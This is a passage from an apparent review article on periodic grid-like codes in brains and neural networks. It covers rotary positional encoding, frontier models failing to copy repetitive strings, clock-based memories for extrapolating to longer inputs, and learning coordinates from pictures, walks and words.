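Normalisation also removes absolute size, but the stored mean and standard deviation can restore it. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a network on normalised inputs to predict the next image of a square that was moving and changing size, then returned the prediction to its original scale. The test squares were on average nearly three times as large as those in training, yet the error was about a twelfth of that without normalisation. A network that receives only one grid module has no such stored values with which to recover the answer's absolute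 position.

### Reviewers' objections and the stated limits

The reviewers also questioned whether the comparisons were fair. *eLife* published their comments in August 2023 with an earlier version of the work, *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Codes Supports Out of Distribution Generalization* (Mondal, Frankland and colleagues, 2023). One reviewer accepted the technical results but wondered whether the model was "really quite bespoke", and called the comparisons "a bit of a straw man". The reviewer suggested that an ordinary LSTM or transformer might learn to adapt to new regions if its training included examples of such shifts. The other reviewer found the results impressive but asked for comparisons with the best methods from other groups and an account of how a brain could carry out the selection.

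In their first assessment, the editors called the evidence convincing but the generality unclear, and noted the limited comparison with earlier work. In assessing the final version, published in August 2024, they called the evidence "compelling" and left out both reservations. Mondal and colleagues had by then added explanations of why selection favours fine modules and a longer discussion of limits. They defended the simple analogies by arguing that standard networks still failed to generalise on them.

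They acknowledge that they computed the code from known properties of grid cells instead of learning it from data, which leaves open how a network could turn raw input into suitable coordinates. They haven't tested other transformations, such as rotation. The phase argument suggests that rotation should cause little trouble, since rotating all four positions together keeps B − A equal to D − C.

Spaces such as trees limit the model more seriously. The analogy task assumes that the same difference means the same relation everywhere, and the selection step assumes that the code divides into frequencies with several phases each. Mondal and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the model. If grid cells can encode trees directly, a possibility they draw from TEM, the selection method could apply unchanged. A network could instead use a code learned by predicting future states, but such a code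 may not divide clearly into frequencies and phases, so the selection method would need changes. They leave open how a brain or network would choose between codes if tasks needed different ones.

They cite a 2022 algorithm by Bozkurt and colleagues as a way neurons might plausibly maximise a determinant. They also predict that when an animal or person repeatedly does a task in one small part of a space, grid cells with fine spacing should increase their firing more than those with coarse spacing. Such a result would support the idea that brains emphasise fine modules during training. To show that this emphasis helps generalisation, researchers would also need to test behaviour outside the trained region, ideally with wrong answers placed one grid spacing from the right one.

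## Periodic codes on sequences longer than those seen in training

Every analogy that Mondal and colleagues tested had four terms, however far they moved it. Longer inputs are a different test. For a transformer, they usually also contain positions the model did not see in training, so the result depends heavily on the positional encoding. The most common encoding for standard attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is already a periodic code.

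### Rotary positional encoding

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced *rotary positional encoding*, which marks position by rotation. Before attention compares a query with a key, rotary encoding splits each into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point around the origin. Each step forward in the text adds a fixed angle to the rotation (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

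Suppose a pair turns by 72° per step, so its period is 5. A query at position 13 then has an angle of 216°, and a key at position 10 has an angle of 0°. At positions 14 and 11 the angles are 288° and 72°, which again differ by 216°. If M(m) is the rotation for position m, q the query and k the key, then

(M(m) q) · (M(n) k) = q · (M(n − m) k),

as *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) derives. The result depends on what the two items contain and how far apart they are, but not on where they stand in the text. This is the same property that lets one movement rule serve every position in a grid code.

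The pairs turn at many speeds. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), the fastest turns by one radian per position, completing a full turn about every 6.3 positions, and the slowest turns by roughly 1/θ radians per position, where θ is a number the designer chooses. With the common setting of θ = 10,000, the slowest pair needs on the order of 50,000 positions for a full turn.

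Training on shorter texts therefore does not cover most angles of the slow pairs. The coarse modules in the analogy experiments had the same problem. He and Wu cite two partial remedies from other researchers. One scales down the positions of a long text to fit the trained range, and the other rounds every period to a whole number.

### Why repetition makes copying hard

Copying a string is a simple test of whether a network can track its position in a sequence. The network can find the last few copied characters in the source and write whatever follows them, or it can count the characters it has copied and fetch the next one by position. Matching the context works well for random strings, but in a long run of one letter every place looks alike, so the network can easily predict the next letter but can't determine when to stop.

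In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on strings with long runs. Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. It returned nothing in 112 of its 750 trials, none of which used a random string.

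In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the first three of these models. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 characters until the string was 1,000 characters long, then changed some characters at random. The more repetitions they left intact, the less accurately the models copied. The models also made errors on a more practical task, turning a list of regularly rising and falling measurements into a Python list. Wen and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, specifically on copying, but it still failed.

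Rotary encoding may make position-based copying hard to learn because it suits retrieval at a fixed distance. A character and its copy are about one string length apart, so the right distance changes with the string's length. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer whose encoding depends only on distance can copy every string of up to five zeros and ones. Two layers with rotary encoding are enough in principle, but the trained two-layer network they examined mixed two methods, with part of its attention going to the markers around the string and part to places with similar context.

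Guo and colleagues point to another limitation of rotary encoding. It rotates the queries and keys, which determine how much weight each item gets, but not the retrieved values. If every source character is b, the weighted average of the source values is the same however attention weights them. Position can then affect the result only indirectly, through the weight on the markers.

Guo and colleagues proved that failure is unavoidable at limited numerical precision for transformers with no positional encoding, and for those that only penalise distance by an amount that eventually stops changing. The proof doesn't cover rotary encoding. The failure comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 1 to 1,000, so a running total can stop growing. Once a run is long enough, one more b no longer changes the network's prediction, so a network that has correctly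 written the last b must then write another. Making the network wider doesn't prevent this.

### Position as four remainders

Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by rotating the retrieved values instead of the queries and keys. Jianlin Su, who also led the work on rotary encoding, had described this operation in 2025. Guo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can use it to copy any string up to a chosen length.

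1. In the first layer, each character attends to the marker that opens its own string, either the source or the copy.
2. The network turns the value it retrieves by an angle proportional to the distance from that marker. Each attention head does this with its own period, so the four angles give the remainders of the distance after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13.
3. In the second layer, the network moves the four phases of the last copied character one step forward and looks for the source position with the same phases.
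4. It writes the character it finds there, or stops if it finds the marker that closes the source.

After 16 copied characters, for example, the phases are 1, 2, 5 and 3. One step forward changes them to 2, 3, 6 and 4. By the Chinese remainder theorem, position 17 is the only one of the first 5,005 positions with these phases.

They then tested whether a network could learn such a method. They fixed the four periods and the layer that used them, and trained the rest. The network had two layers and was trained on random strings, strings of a single letter and strings made of blocks, all between 1 and 2,000 characters long. A copy counted as correct only if every character and the end mark were right. At each step, the researchers gave the network the correct preceding characters. This doesn't make a perfect copy any easier, because a network that had made no errors would have written the same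 characters itself.

The table shows the share of perfect copies near length 2,000, still within the training range, averaged over three training runs.

| Positional encoding | Random | Moderately repeated | One letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.750 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| Rotary | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.257 |
| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | 0.997 | 0.927 | 0.122 |
| Distance penalty, some heads limited to nearby items | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.056 |
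| Added sines and cosines | 0.969 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Rotated values | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The network with rotated values outperformed the other networks, which had six layers and were twice as wide, so its advantage didn't come from being larger. It also did well on strings longer than those seen in training, up to the length at which its phases repeat.

| Strings | Average for lengths 2,008 to 5,000 | Length 5,008 |
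| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.980 | 0.0035 |
| Moderately repeated | 0.996 | 0.25 |
| One letter | 0.998 | 0.56 |

The averages do not show that, in two of the three runs, accuracy on random strings fell below 50% at some length before 5,000. The collapse after 5,005, however, occurred in every run for random and moderately repeated strings. At length 5,008, the closing marker is at position 5,009, which has the same phases as position 4. Single-letter strings are less affected because confusing two b's does no harm, although their results varied from 0.03 to 0.91 between runs.

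In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues used the same four periods to rotate queries and keys instead of values. This network trained for longer but made no perfect copies of any type of string at length 2,000. On single-letter strings, it predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end mark. The right periods are therefore not enough, because the network must also be able to pass the phases to its next layer. The experiment doesn't show that the code in the values has to be periodic, because the researchers didn't try a non-periodic code there.

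### New combinations of familiar phases

Testing on longer strings also tests new combinations of phases. The four periods allow 5,005 combinations, and the training strings, which have up to 2,000 characters, contain only the first 40% of them. But the product of any three periods is at most 1,001, so every possible combination of three phases occurs in training. Position 3,000, for example, has a new combination of four phases, but any three of them also occur together at a position seen in training.

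| Position | Period 5 | Period 7 | Period 11 | Period 13 | Match with position 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | −1.90 |
| 270 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −0.58 |
| 305 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | −1.35 |
| 998 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | −1.81 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

The last column uses the score from the method that Guo and colleagues proved correct. For each period, it takes the cosine of the angle between the two phases and subtracts 1, then adds the four results. A perfect match scores 0 and every other position scores less. The network can therefore compare each phase separately, without converting the four phases to 3,000. Attention then picks the position with the highest score. A network that learned this comparison on familiar combinations would handle new ones the same way, and the results suggest that the trained network learned something close to it.

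This is compositional generalisation in the strict sense, and the missing combinations form one large block instead of a random sample. It is easier than the lamp test in one respect, because any three of the four phases occur together in training, whereas the two settings of a held-out state on the lamp grid never do.

The experiment also uses the capacity of the code, which the analogy experiments gave up by keeping a single module. No three of the periods can uniquely label 2,000 positions, so the network needed all four to copy the longest training strings. If the training strings had been at most 300 characters long, periods 5, 7 and 11 would have been enough, and the network could have learned to ignore the fourth. It might then have failed soon after position 385.

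### Copying by line and column

Wen and colleagues solve the copying problem by giving each item two coordinates, a row and a column. In their *2D-RoPE*, every line break starts a new row at column 0. Half of the number pairs in each query and key rotate with the row and the other half with the column, as in some vision models. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, a character and its copy are always the same offset apart, whatever the length of the string, so a single layer can learn to attend to that offset.

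A one-layer network trained on strings of up to 100 characters perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times as long, and a 12-layer network copied strings 100 times as long. Wen and colleagues also trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then on copying random two-symbol strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, often with one symbol more common than the other. The table gives the percentage copied correctly by the largest models. The copying training did not include the highly repetitive type of string.

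| Strings and encoding | About 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, rotary | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Highly repetitive, rotary | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Highly repetitive, 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

Replacing ordinary rotary encoding with 2D-RoPE didn't harm other abilities much. On common-sense questions, the largest model scored 46.8% with 2D-RoPE and 45.9% without it, while the smallest did slightly worse with it.

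Like the network with rotated values, 2D-RoPE measures position from the start of each string. It uses rotations to tell columns apart, but their periods aren't chosen to be coprime, and it has no sharp limit like 5,005. In both cases, much of the benefit probably comes from measuring position from the right starting point, which a periodic code alone doesn't provide.

2D-RoPE gets that starting point from a fixed rule about line breaks. When Wen and colleagues separated the source and copy with an asterisk instead, most of the advantage on longer strings disappeared, but a variant that learns when to start a new row kept the advantage. Columns also help less with other tasks. In reversal, for example, the first character of the answer comes from the last column of the source, so the distance between columns again depends on the length of the string.

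### Reversal with a hidden counter

He and Wu propose a more general memory, which can support reversal as well as copying. It consists of *clocks*, each made of several modules that move together. A learned controller moves the clocks but never receives their phases. At each step, it can look up what it recorded the last time a clock showed its current reading. The lookup returns only that record, or a signal that none exists.

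The following example reverses the string "grid" with a clock of periods 2 and 3.

| Step | Phases | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1 | record g |
| 2 | 0, 2 | record r |
| 3 | 1, 0 | record i |
| 4 | 0, 1 | record d |
| 5 | 0, 1 | find and write d |
| 6 | 1, 0 | find and write i |
| 7 | 0, 2 | find and write r |
| 8 | 1, 1 | find and write g |

The clock moves forward while the string arrives, stays still for the first output, and then moves back. The clock moves further for a longer string, but the controller's task doesn't change. With two kinds of symbol, the controller handles only eight situations, defined by whether it is receiving input or producing output, which symbol has arrived, and which symbol it has retrieved. All eight occur in strings of length 2.

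The controller's answers therefore don't depend on a quantity that grows with the input. If they did, training wouldn't determine the rule for longer inputs. He and Wu prove that if a learner can meet only a finite number of situations, and the input fits in its memory, some finite training length is enough to rule out every wrong rule. However, that length can be large, and the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find a rule consistent with the training data.

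To copy a string, the controller resets the clock and runs it forward again. To handle nested brackets, it moves the clock forward at each opening bracket and back at each closing one, so it can recover what it was doing before the bracket opened.

### Fifteen tasks at up to 500 symbols

In the experiments, the controller was a recurrent network with 256 units and three clocks, each with periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. It could move each clock by up to two steps in either direction or reset it. He and Wu trained it on 15 standard tasks with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on lengths 41 to 500. The table gives the average percentage of correct output symbols over three training runs. Guessing gives about 50% on tasks with two possible symbols and 20% on those with five.

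| Task | LSTM | Transformer, rotary | Controller with clocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the first and last symbols differ? | 100.0 | 50.4 | 100.0 |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 100.0 | 49.9 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 99.7 | 20.0 | 99.9 |
| Final position on a ring of five | 50.2 | 22.7 | 89.5 |
| Reverse a string | 59.8 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Read out a stack after additions and removals | 62.5 | 49.0 | 100.0 |
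| Write a string twice | 54.0 | 50.5 | 100.0 |
| Find the symbol missing from a doubled string | 100.0 | 52.2 | 99.5 |
| Write every second symbol, then the rest | 54.6 | 50.7 | 100.0 |
| Add binary numbers | 52.4 | 48.9 | 99.4 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | 37.3 | 19.9 | 27.0 |
| Solve an equation modulo 5 | 28.4 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | 90.6 | 28.1 | 58.9 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 51.4 | 49.8 | 53.9 |
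| Take a square root | 54.4 | 50.2 | 54.4 |

The controller with clocks reached at least 99% near its longest training length in 30 of its 45 runs, and 27 of those also averaged at least 99% on the longer inputs. Of the 19 LSTM runs that fitted their training lengths, 12 extrapolated, all on tasks that a network can solve with a few fixed internal states. Nineteen transformer runs, with either rotary encoding or no positional encoding, also fitted their training lengths, but none extrapolated. The comparison slightly favours the clocks, because He and Wu allowed the controller with clocks up to six attempts per run and the other networks only three.

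The remaining tasks went unsolved for different reasons. For multiplication and square roots, no known method using this kind of memory can produce the output at the required pace. Sorting five kinds of symbol requires four separate counts, so three clocks are too few for He and Wu's method. With a fourth clock, one of three runs sorted perfectly.

The failures on bracketed arithmetic and equations show that a network with a suitable memory won't necessarily learn to use it. He and Wu wrote controllers by hand that solve both tasks with a single clock, but training didn't find such solutions. On bracketed arithmetic, two of the three trained controllers did almost as well on short inputs when the researchers disabled the memory. They had evidently learned to hold short expressions in their own internal state, which doesn't work for longer ones.

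### Larger clocks and shorter training

Because the controller never receives the phases, He and Wu could replace the clocks after training. A clock with periods 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 has 83 units and 1,062,347 different readings. With these clocks, all three controllers trained to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error, as did three controllers trained on strings of at most five symbols.

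If the string is longer than the clock's range, the clock returns to old readings and the controller finds the wrong records. For a range of L and a random string of n zeros and ones, the first L answers should be right and half of the rest should be right by chance. The expected accuracy is

(L + (n − L)/2) / n.

With periods 3, 4 and 5, for example, L is 60, so the formula gives 83% for a string of 90 symbols. The measured results differed from the formula by 0.27 percentage points on average. He and Wu note that their theory also predicts the limit of 5,005 in the copying experiment by Guo and colleagues.

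Within that range, the clocks gave exactly the same outputs as ordinary counters with no upper limit, so periodicity doesn't explain why the rule carries over to longer inputs here. That comes from hiding the counter's value and matching it exactly. Periodicity lets a small number of units serve as a very large counter.

Exact matching was essential for accuracy on longer sequences. In one variant, He and Wu let the memory return a blend of records with similar readings, which is closer to ordinary attention. All 15 runs still fitted sequences of the training lengths, but at length 500, accuracy on the four tasks that need the memory fell to between 48% and 71%. The strength of an inexact match depends on the distance between readings, and longer inputs produce distances that did not occur in training.

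Giving the controller information about its position was less consistently harmful. A controller given a count of its steps learned to ignore the count in reversal and still got every answer right at length 500. In modular arithmetic it used the count, and accuracy fell to between 29% and 67%. He and Wu could detect this difference on short inputs by shifting the count and checking whether the answers changed, so the test can reveal a risk of failure without long examples.

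Training on very short inputs can also produce a wrong rule that uses the memory. Controllers that learned binary addition from inputs of up to 10 symbols did well on such inputs but got none of the sums of two 100-bit numbers right. Controllers trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% of those sums right.

### How much of the solution was built in

He and Wu built the memory by hand, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these results support the acquisition claim. They supplied the periods, the movement rule, the reset, the exact matching and the rule favouring the most recent record. The controller had to learn only how to move the clocks, what to record and how to use the records it retrieved.

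Earlier networks with a built-in memory also extrapolate. On the same set of tasks, the best published network with a *stack*, a memory that returns the latest item first, scored 100% on reversal. The best one with a *tape*, a memory that the network can move along in both directions and write to, scored 100% on all five tasks that the clocks solved but the LSTMs and transformers didn't. He and Wu acknowledge this, and prove that a clock with its records can function as a tape. Their comparison with LSTMs and transformers therefore largely compares networks that have a suitable memory with networks that don't.

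The controllers still had to learn, from inputs and answers alone, to move a clock backwards for reversal and to reset one for copying. They used the same memory for nine different tasks, whereas the tape network's best scores depended on a special move that jumps by the length of the input. He and Wu also ran the trained controllers with simulated rings of neurons in place of the clocks, and without noise the outputs were the same on all 1,920 test inputs. So a brain could in principle implement such a memory, though this isn't evidence that one does.

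Guo and colleagues built less into their network than He and Wu did into their machine. The network's periods were fixed, but it had to learn which marker to measure from and how to compare the phases, and its comparison worked for combinations it hadn't seen in training. In He and Wu's machine, the memory does that comparison by design, so new combinations of phases never reach the part that learns. He and Wu's result is broader because it covers many procedures, but it is weaker evidence that a network can learn to read a periodic code. Even learning to control the clocks took careful training. With a simpler training method and at most three attempts per run, the machine solved five tasks instead of nine.

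## Where the coordinates come from, and spaces that do not fit a grid

The copying networks get their positions by counting symbols, but a picture or a word has no such count. The *mapping problem* is that a network has to give such an input a position, or at least work out how far it is from the previous input, before a grid-like code can help.

### From a picture to a position

A 16-by-16-pixel drawing of a bird is a list of 256 numbers, but the bird's position in the bird space takes only two, neck length and leg length. A network that computed two other numbers from the drawing could lose information. If it computed the bird's height and the amount of ink, a bird with a neck of 2 and legs of 4 would get the same position as one with a neck of 4 and legs of 2.

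A mapping can also give every bird its own position and still break the movement rule. Suppose a network places necks of length 1, 2, 3 and 4 at positions 1, 4, 9 and 16. Making the neck one unit longer is then a shift of 3, 5 or 7, depending on the starting length. A network that learned the shift from length 1 to length 2 would get the shift from length 3 to length 4 wrong.

The best spacing depends on the task. On an ordinary number line, adding 3 is the same shift everywhere. If a number's position is its logarithm to base 2, doubling always shifts it by 1, whether from 3 to 6 or from 10 to 20. But adding 3 now moves the number 3 by 1 and the number 10 by only 0.38. No single line gives both operations a constant shift.

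Most of the models in earlier sections start after this step. Mondal and colleagues supplied coordinates as whole numbers. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine learns its position code but is given the name of each move, as Iyer, Chandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flexible mapping of abstract domains by grid cells*. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model* that Vector-HaSH finds its shifts by memorising each whole sequence, so it doesn't extract moves that several sequences share.

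### Learning the moves from pictures and video

Iyer and colleagues look for moves instead of positions. Their network receives two successive pictures and compresses the change between them into a few numbers. These numbers must meet two main conditions. The network must be able to apply them to the second picture to predict a third that it hasn't received, and they must add up to zero along any path that returns to its starting picture.

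Uneven coordinates such as 1, 4, 9 and 16 also satisfy the zero-sum condition, because differences between positions always cancel around a loop. The even spacing must therefore come from the rest of the training, in which the network must predict the result of combined moves and give small changes a similar size in every direction.

The table compares the recovered moves with the true ones after the best linear fit. PCA, Isomap and UMAP are standard methods for reducing many measurements to a few.

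| Inputs | Iyer and colleagues | PCA | Isomap | UMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blob changing in width and height | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Bird with two changing lengths | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Bird with three changing lengths | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| Group of moving blobs | 0.02 | 1.94 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Sound changing in pitch | 0.02 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After a linear adjustment, the recovered moves also drove a simulated grid module, whose units then fired in hexagonal patterns across the two-dimensional spaces. Recovering the moves is an advance on supplying them, but the conditions were favourable. The inputs were simple and artificial, and no two states looked alike. In the main experiments every training path was a closed loop, so training could always use the fact that the path ended where it started. The experiments measured how accurate the moves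 were, but did not test whether a network that uses them handles withheld combinations.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on real video clips of people handling objects, without action labels. The model compresses the change between frames into a move, then turns the move into shifts of activity on a set of simulated rings. In tests on computer-rendered objects from outside the training data, a small classifier given only the move could tell whether an object was rotating, sliding or changing size with 90.6% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. With an ordinary network in place of the rings, accuracy was 87.7%, and for three earlier video models it was between 64% and 83%.

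The model also passed a version of the new-content test. It applied the moves from a video of a yellow apple turning to a picture of a red apple. The red apple turned in the same way, although its colours drifted over successive frames.

The moves still depend partly on the scene. When a simulated robot carried out the same action in different surroundings, the recovered moves had an average cosine similarity of 0.235, where 1 would mean the same direction. The model also computes each shift from both the move and the current code, so a move may not have the same effect everywhere. Zhang and colleagues name scenes with several independent objects as a major remaining challenge.

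### Coordinates from a random walk

A network can also derive coordinates from experience of which states follow which. The *successor representation* describes a state by the visits an agent can expect to make to every state from there, with later visits counting for less:

SR(s, s′) = Σ γᵗ P(agent is at s′ after t steps from s).

The sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. For example, suppose an agent steps left or right at random on a ring of six states, with γ = 0.5. If it starts in state 0, its expected discounted visits are 1.16 to state 0, 0.31 to each neighbour, 0.09 to each state two steps away and 0.04 to the state opposite.

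An *eigenvector* of this table is a pattern of values over the states that multiplication by the table only rescales. The ring's eigenvectors include the following.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats every 6 states | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Repeats every 3 states | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.80 |
| Repeats every 2 states | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |

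Periodic coordinates thus emerge from random movement, without predefined axes. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017), Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that such patterns, with the negative values removed, correspond to grid cells.

The eigenvectors resemble real grid cells poorly. A wave on the ring has at most two independent versions, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas a real module has many cells with evenly spread shifts. In two-dimensional rooms, many of the eigenvectors are stripes or shapeless blobs, especially if the room isn't square. Clean grids also appear only if the agent wanders at random, while real grid cells keep their hexagonal pattern under a wider range of behaviour.

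*Prediction and Generalisation over Directed Actions by Grid Cells* (2020) extends the approach to moves in a chosen direction, which makes path integration possible. For the pair of waves that repeat every six states, one step forward on the ring is a 60° rotation, as in the rotation rule for phases.

The main difficulty for compositional generalisation is that the method starts with a separate label for every state. It gives no position to a bird the agent has never seen, even if the agent has seen its neck length and its leg length in other birds.

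### One model for rooms and words

Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025), in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, apply one version of this method to both rooms and text. They adjust the successor representation for how common each state is,

SI(s, s′) = log SR(s, s′) − log P(s′),

and replace negative values with 0. They then look for short lists of non-negative numbers that approximately reproduce the result.

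In a room of 30 by 30 positions, an average of 27.6% of the model's 100 units were grid-like. With weights learned for each move, the code followed about 969 of 1,000 random ten-step paths correctly. The researchers also treated English Wikipedia as a walk through 9,376 words and gave each word a code of 300 units. Many of these units responded to a recognisable concept, such as games or presidents.

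A simplified version with four units shows how the model solves analogies.

| Word | French | German | Country | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Berlin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| France + Berlin − Germany | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the code for Paris. Only the "country" and "capital" units had to change. In the full model, changing 2 of the 300 units worked almost as well as changing all of them. Other word models lost much of their accuracy when limited to 2 units.

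The same arithmetic produced a map of a new room. Haga and colleagues trained the model on an empty room, a room with barrier A and a room with barrier B. They added the codes for the two rooms with barriers and subtracted the code for the empty one. In a room with both barriers, this combined code led to shorter paths than the code from either single-barrier room. Changing as few as four units gave the full benefit, and none of the four was grid-like in the empty room. Combining only the grid-like units didn't help.

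This is a new combination of familiar parts, but the units that make it work aren't periodic. The method failed when the two barriers touched, probably because the effect of one barrier then depends on the other.

Haga and colleagues show that one procedure can produce both kinds of code, but no single value of the discount γ in their tests suited both rooms and words. Grid-like units became rarer when γ was 0.98 or lower, while the concept units deteriorated when it was 0.95 or higher.

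### Planning from a sense of direction

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, use coordinates to imagine routes to a goal. Their generative cognitive map learner (GCML) learns how each action changes the code, and also the reverse, which action produces a given change. To plan, it scores the actions by

W(s\* − s),

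where s is the current code, s\* is the code for the goal and W is a learned matrix. It adds noise, picks the action with the highest score among those available, predicts the next state and repeats. The noise makes it produce several different routes, and a new goal requires no further training.

For navigation, a related model with grid cells explored all of a square arena except the lower left quarter. It visited positions on the left and positions at the bottom, but none that were both, so this quarter resembles the held-out block on the lamp grid. The imagined routes still crossed the unexplored quarter.

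Lin and colleagues computed the activity of the 1,000 grid cells from the true position, so the model didn't have to solve the mapping problem. Periodicity probably contributed little. About half the cells had wavelengths longer than the arena's width, and the activity of the largest-scale cells formed a nearly flat sheet, which works much like ordinary coordinates.

The GCML learned its codes for a random network of 32 states from 200 random walks of 32 steps each. With little noise, most of its routes between two chosen states were as short as possible. On networks of up to 160 states, its routes were slightly longer than the shortest possible, but it visited far fewer states than three exact search methods.

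The most compositional task was to break a silhouette on a 10 by 10 grid into given building blocks. The model trained on 18,000 silhouettes made from five blocks. When tested on 2,000 made from eight, it solved nearly all of them within a few attempts. It also handled goals that required adding blocks, although it had trained only on removing them.

The model learned the effect of each action from examples, but it didn't have to learn a code for the silhouettes, because each one was already coded as 100 pixels. Removing a given block always subtracts the same pixels, adding it back undoes the removal, and the order of removals doesn't affect the result. Silhouettes therefore meet the three conditions on moves without a periodic code. Lin and colleagues also specified for the model which blocks would fit and built in a preference for blocks that cover protruding pixels.

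### More than two dimensions

Real concepts may need many more than two axes. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, a 2022 review, notes that the human experiments on abstract spaces varied very few attributes, so it is unknown how their results apply to less constrained tasks.

A single network that holds a position in memory needs about Kᴺ cells to distinguish K settings on each of N dimensions, whereas N separate networks, one for each dimension, need about N × K in total. The table compares the two for 10 settings per dimension.

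| Dimensions | One network for all dimensions | One network per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 100 |

Separate networks need few neurons, but each has to be assigned to a dimension in advance. If the task later needs fewer dimensions, the spare networks do not help represent the remaining ones. Klukas, Lewis and Fiete (2020), in *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells*, propose keeping ordinary two-dimensional modules and giving each a different mixture of all the dimensions.

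Suppose the birds also vary in wing length. One module receives neck length plus wing length on one axis and leg length on the other. A second module receives neck length on one axis and leg length plus wing length on the other.

| Neck | Legs | Wings | Input to module 1 | Input to module 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 7, 5 | 4, 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7, 5 | 5, 7 |

Module 1 responds the same way to these birds, but module 2 does not. Any change that leaves both modules' inputs the same must leave all three lengths the same. Klukas and colleagues use random mixtures, which almost always have this property as long as M modules represent no more than 2M dimensions.

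The phases still repeat, so the modules must also provide range. In simulations with one to nine modules and three to six dimensions, the range along each dimension grew exponentially with the number of modules. The growth depended on 2M − N, the number of phase coordinates beyond those the space requires. If a task has one fewer dimension, the same modules cover a longer range along the remaining ones.

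Five modules, about as many as researchers have found in a rat, could thus represent at most 10 dimensions, with no spare coordinates to extend the range. The word codes of Haga and colleagues have 300 dimensions, which would need at least 150 modules. The proposal makes it plausible that a grid system could represent moderately rich spaces, but it does not solve the mapping problem, because the modules still need to receive the right N-dimensional moves.

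### Grids in three dimensions and grids that bend

The most direct way to test what grid cells do with a third dimension is in physical space. Mathis, Stemmler and Herz (2015), in *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, calculated that a hexagonal lattice would give the best resolution on a surface. For an animal moving freely in three dimensions, the best would be a face-centred cubic lattice, which is how greengrocers stack oranges.

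Recordings don't show such a lattice. Klukas and colleagues describe experiments in which climbing rats had grid-like firing in two dimensions, but with firing spots stretched along the third. In flying bats and in rats moving through wire-mesh cubes, the spots were compact in all three dimensions but had no clear regular arrangement. Bats crawling on a flat surface had ordinary hexagonal grids.

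Stretched spots are consistent with each module receiving a two-dimensional mixture. But the mixtures should differ between modules, so their spots should stretch in different directions, and most of the stretched spots in climbing rats were close to vertical. Klukas and colleagues suggest that the compact spots in bats might belong to cells that combine several modules. They accept that their theory would be wrong if the grid cells themselves coded three dimensions without stretched spots. The recordings so far give little support to any single account of how grids represent more than two dimensions.

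Even on a flat floor, the lattice bends near walls and shifts around rewards. If the brain uses this distorted lattice as its code, a move learned in one place no longer transfers accurately to another. Suppose a module with a period of 8 steps represents the lamp's brightness, and its spacing shrinks near the top of the dial. Each turn there then shifts the phase by more than the same turn lower down.

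| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even phase | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bent phase | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

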